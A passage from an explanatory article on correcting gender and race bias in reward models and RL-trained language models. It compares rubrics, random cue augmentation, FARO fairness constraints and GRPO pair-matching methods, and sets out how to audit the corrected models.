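Something similar probably happened with the real applications. The model favored women before the researchers added any bias, likely because information was missing, and averaging removed this preference as if it were prejudice against men.

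### What a rubric leaves uncorrected

The rubric includes only information that should count, whereas the other remedies start with the whole application and try to remove gender. Isley and colleagues worked with admissions officers to define 396 measures, of which 335 came from transcripts (such as grades in calculus), 39 from recommendation letters, and the rest from essays and résumés. A language model read each application and filled in the measures. When the output of early versions of the model differed sharply from the officers' judgments, the researchers looked for relevant information they had missed.

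The finished rubric contained little information about gender, with an AUC of 61.7 percent. Models that used it showed almost no gap in the paired test, regardless of how much bias the researchers had added to the training scores. The classes these models admitted were also the most gender-balanced and had the highest original scores.

The comparison gives the rubric an advantage, because the researchers treated the officers' original scores as the truth and built the rubric from the scoring guide the officers had followed. They therefore repeated the experiment with students who had enrolled in 2024, using first-year grades in quantitative courses as the truth. The rubric again selected better students than the embeddings did, though this check covers only people the program had already admitted.

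Passing the paired test is weak evidence that a rubric is good. When the researchers kept only a random tenth of the features, the gap stayed near zero, but the model admitted weaker students than it did with all the features.

A rubric also can't prevent biased labels from distorting how much each criterion counts. Suppose that half the applicants are women, the model's only input is whether each person has done public service, and the labels add half a point for men and subtract half a point for women. Two thirds of the people who have done public service are women, compared with 36 percent of those who haven't. The label bias therefore lowers the average score of the first group by 0.17 points and raises that of the second by 0.14. The model will learn that public service is worth about 1.7 points instead of the correct 2. Editing a name doesn't change the model's input, so every matched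 pair gets equal scores, yet the model undervalues something that women do more often.

Isley and colleagues tested this weakness by adding points for applicants who had majored in business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men, and subtracting points from everyone else. The rubric model still showed almost no gap in the paired test and still admitted more women than the embedding model. But the quality of the class it admitted fell as the bias grew, eventually below that of the embedding model's class. The rubric included each applicant's major, so the model could learn the bias directly.

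A developer can find this kind of problem by checking whether each criterion predicts a trusted outcome as strongly as the model assumes. People also have to agree on what belongs in the rubric. For a chatbot, the criteria might include accuracy, clarity and how well the answer fits the question. But if they included "professional tone," the model could still penalize a dialect.

### Adding random cues to the training data

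A simple way to stop a cue from affecting a reward model's score is to add the cue at random to the training data. Kumar and colleagues made several copies of each comparison and put randomly chosen statements, such as "I am a woman," in front of the two responses, without changing the record of which response people preferred. Because the statements appeared equally often on preferred and rejected responses, they no longer helped predict the choice, and the model was less likely to learn to give them weight.

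The researchers tried this with Llama 2 7B on both the Reddit and the Anthropic data. Statements about gender or race then changed the model's accuracy much less, and its preference for one group over another fell to nearly zero. Its accuracy without these statements stayed almost the same.

The models kept one clear preference, for responses with no statement over responses with one. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned to tell necessary from unnecessary information. But this preference could also disadvantage people who mention who they are, even though the models treat all the groups alike.

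The correction partly carried over to new cues. A model trained with random statements about race was also less affected by statements about gender, though it was still more affected than a model trained with gender statements. Both cues were short sentences in the same position, so this is weak evidence that the correction would work for names or dialects.

Kumar and colleagues assume that the statements would not have changed which response people preferred. That is reasonable for most legal questions, but not if someone asks for advice from women who have been through a difficult pregnancy. Developers who use this method should leave out comparisons in which the group matters. As with averaging, if a cue made up for missing information, using random cues makes the model lose that information.

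### Constraints on group averages

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, change the training objective instead of the data. A reward model assigns a probability to the response the person chose in each recorded comparison. Their method, FARO, limits how much the average of this probability can differ between groups.

Suppose the average is 0.72 for men and 0.66 for women, and the developer allows a difference of 0.02. Training adds a penalty for the excess of 0.04 and keeps raising its weight until the difference falls to 0.02. The model can reach this target by predicting women's choices better or men's choices worse. The ordinary training loss discourages the second option but doesn't rule it out.

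The method has three versions. Demographic parity compares the overall averages, as in this example. Equalized odds does so separately for comparisons the model ranks correctly and those it ranks incorrectly. Counterfactual fairness, as the paper uses the term, compares groups among people who share some other characteristic that may legitimately matter, such as age. Despite its name, it doesn't compare two versions of the same text. A reward model could satisfy all three constraints and still subtract points from every answer signed by a woman, so it would still need a paired test.

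Choi and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

difference between groups ≤ allowed difference + optimization error + sampling error.

More computation reduces the optimization error. The sampling error depends on the size of the smallest group and is ten times larger with 100 comparisons than with 10,000, so the guarantee is weakest for small minorities. The proof also relies on convexity, which neural network training generally lacks, so it gives reason to expect the method to work but does not guarantee that it will for a particular model.

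A second theorem covers the policy, the language model that a developer trains with the reward model. Under this theorem, a policy trained with the constrained reward is no less fair than one trained with an ordinary reward, apart from a small error, but both could still be unfair. The proof assumes that a smaller difference in the reward model can't lead to a larger one in the policy. This is doubtful because the constraint applies to recorded responses and the policy writes new ones.

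Another bound limits how much less fair a policy can become during training:

unfairness after training ≤ unfairness before training + √(2 × KL divergence).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Once it reaches 0.5, the last term reaches 1. This is the largest possible difference between two probabilities, so the bound no longer excludes anything.

The researchers tested the method on three small language models, using preference data from PRISM. They measured bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people. Some of its questions don't contain enough information to answer, and the bias score rises when a model answers them with stereotypes instead of "unknown."

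| Model | Original | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 8.0 |

Bias fell in every case, and accuracy never dropped by more than 2 percentage points. But the first column shows the original language models, so some of the improvement may come from training on PRISM rather than from the constraints. A comparison with a reward model trained on the same data without constraints would show how much the constraints contributed.

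### Correcting the policy during reinforcement learning

A developer who can't retrain a reward model can try to limit its effect on the policy. Demir and colleagues first fine-tuned a small language model on 10,000 conversations that never mentioned people. The resulting model treated groups alike but wasn't very helpful. They then trained it for 1,000 steps with GRPO on invariant pairs, in which the user's race or gender should not affect the answer.

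Ordinary GRPO made the answers more helpful and increased the differences between groups. By the end of training, the model trained this way had the largest gap on DiscrimEval, a test of yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. It also had the lowest accuracy on questions in which two groups should get equal treatment.

The researchers compared this with four ways of linking the two prompts in a pair:

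- **Response matching** penalizes the model if the two prompts lead it to predict different next words.
- **Reward symmetrization** scores each response under both prompts and uses the average.
- **Reward expectation matching** pushes the average reward for the two prompts together.
- **Transformed reward expectation matching** does the same, but compares the two sets of responses under the same prompt.

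Response matching compares the predictions for one word at a time, after identical text. This keeps the two answers similar at first, but a small difference in wording can make the rest of the answers diverge. In one example, two users asked what a change management executive does, one specifying a man and the other a woman. The answer about the man gave a general job description and noted that gender doesn't matter, while the answer about the woman made promoting gender equality a central part of the job.

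Reward symmetrization lowers the credit for a response that scores well only under its own prompt, but it doesn't penalize the difference between the two scores. A response with scores of 10 and 2 averages 6, so it gets more credit than one with scores of 5 and 5. The resulting model often added paragraphs about the user's race or gender, possibly because they scored well under both prompts.

Reward expectation matching does penalize the difference. It adjusts the usual GRPO reward for each response as follows:

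adjustment = −α × (own prompt's average − other prompt's average) × (response's score − average of the other responses to its prompt).

The setting α controls the strength of the correction, and the researchers used 0.1. Suppose responses to the male prompt average 3 and responses to the female prompt average 2. A male-prompt response that scores 1 point above the others loses 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1, while a female-prompt response with the same lead gains 0.1. Training then pushes less strongly toward high-scoring answers for men and more strongly for women, so part of the gap may close because men's answers improve less.

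This method compares scores across prompts, but those scores have no common scale. It would target the reward model's constant advantage of about 0.24 points for white and male prompts even if both groups received the same answers.

The transformed version avoids the problem. It swaps the gendered words in the answers written for men and scores them under the female prompt alongside the answers written for women. It then repeats the comparison under the male prompt. Any constant that belongs to a prompt affects both sets of answers equally and cancels out.

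### What the training experiments found

To evaluate the answers, Demir and colleagues had three language models rate them on four criteria:

- whether the advice would be the same for the other group;
- whether the answer assumed the same ability;
- whether the tone was neutral;
- whether it avoided unnecessary comments about race or gender.

Ordinary GRPO scored lowest on all four. The transformed method had the highest overall score, and its remaining faults were mostly unnecessary comments or disclaimers rather than different advice. All four methods retained most of the gain in helpfulness.

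These ratings don't directly compare the two answers in a pair, because each judge saw only one of them and had to imagine how the model would have answered the other user. The three judges gave identical ratings 81 percent of the time, but mostly because nearly all ratings were high. After a correction for chance, their agreement was only fair. The researchers also chose the value of α partly because it gave the transformed method its best rating, which may have helped that method slightly in the comparison.

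A separate measurement supports the result. After ordinary GRPO, answers written for one group scored higher under that group's prompt than answers written for the other group. The difference was smaller with the transformed method but remained, at 0.41 to 0.97 points.

None of the four methods restored the starting model's even treatment. Reward expectation matching, for example, left the model with a much larger gap on DiscrimEval than it had at the start. Increasing α to 0.2 in the transformed method reduced that gap but also lowered the reward, the judges' ratings and the accuracy on equal-treatment questions. The starting model is hard to match because it had learned little about tailoring answers to anyone. Still, a developer who uses one of these methods should expect it to slow the growth of bias, not prevent it. Removing the reward model's own preference for tailored answers would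 address the cause more directly.

### Testing the corrected model

Redaction and averaging use the same edits as the original audit, so they pass it automatically, and repeating it is not enough. Before choosing a correction, a developer can set aside some cues for a new audit. If the correction used names and pronouns, the new audit could use dialect or details of a person's background. The developer can also check how well a separate model predicts the group from the remaining inputs, as Isley and colleagues did for the redacted applications.

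The new audit should include cases in which the group ought to matter. A model that ignores gender everywhere would pass every invariant pair but give bad answers about prostate cancer. Demir and colleagues tested for this by training on a mixture of prompts and applying their corrections only to invariant pairs. On dependent pairs, in which good answers differ between groups, the judges' ratings fell with ordinary GRPO but stayed close to the starting level with the corrections. On the benchmarks, however, the transformed method answered fewer questions correctly when the groups needed different treatment, and its gap on DiscrimEval was no smaller than ordinary GRPO's.

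Developers should measure accuracy against data that the bias hasn't affected. If raters favored men, a corrected model will agree with them less often and may look less accurate because it is fairer, as the rubric model did in the admissions study. Developers can use outcomes they trust, or collect a small set of careful judgments from people who can't see the cue. They should report accuracy and average scores separately for each group, since a gap can also close because one group's results got worse.

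Finally, the developer should train a policy with the corrected reward model and test its open-ended answers, because multiple-choice tests can miss the problem. On BBQ, the model trained with ordinary GRPO was more accurate and showed less stereotyping than the starting model, even though its open-ended answers had become worse on all four of the judges' criteria. For comparison, the developer could train one policy with the original reward model and another with the corrected one, using the same starting point and prompts. Repeating both runs several times would show whether the difference between the two policies is larger than the variation between repeated runs.
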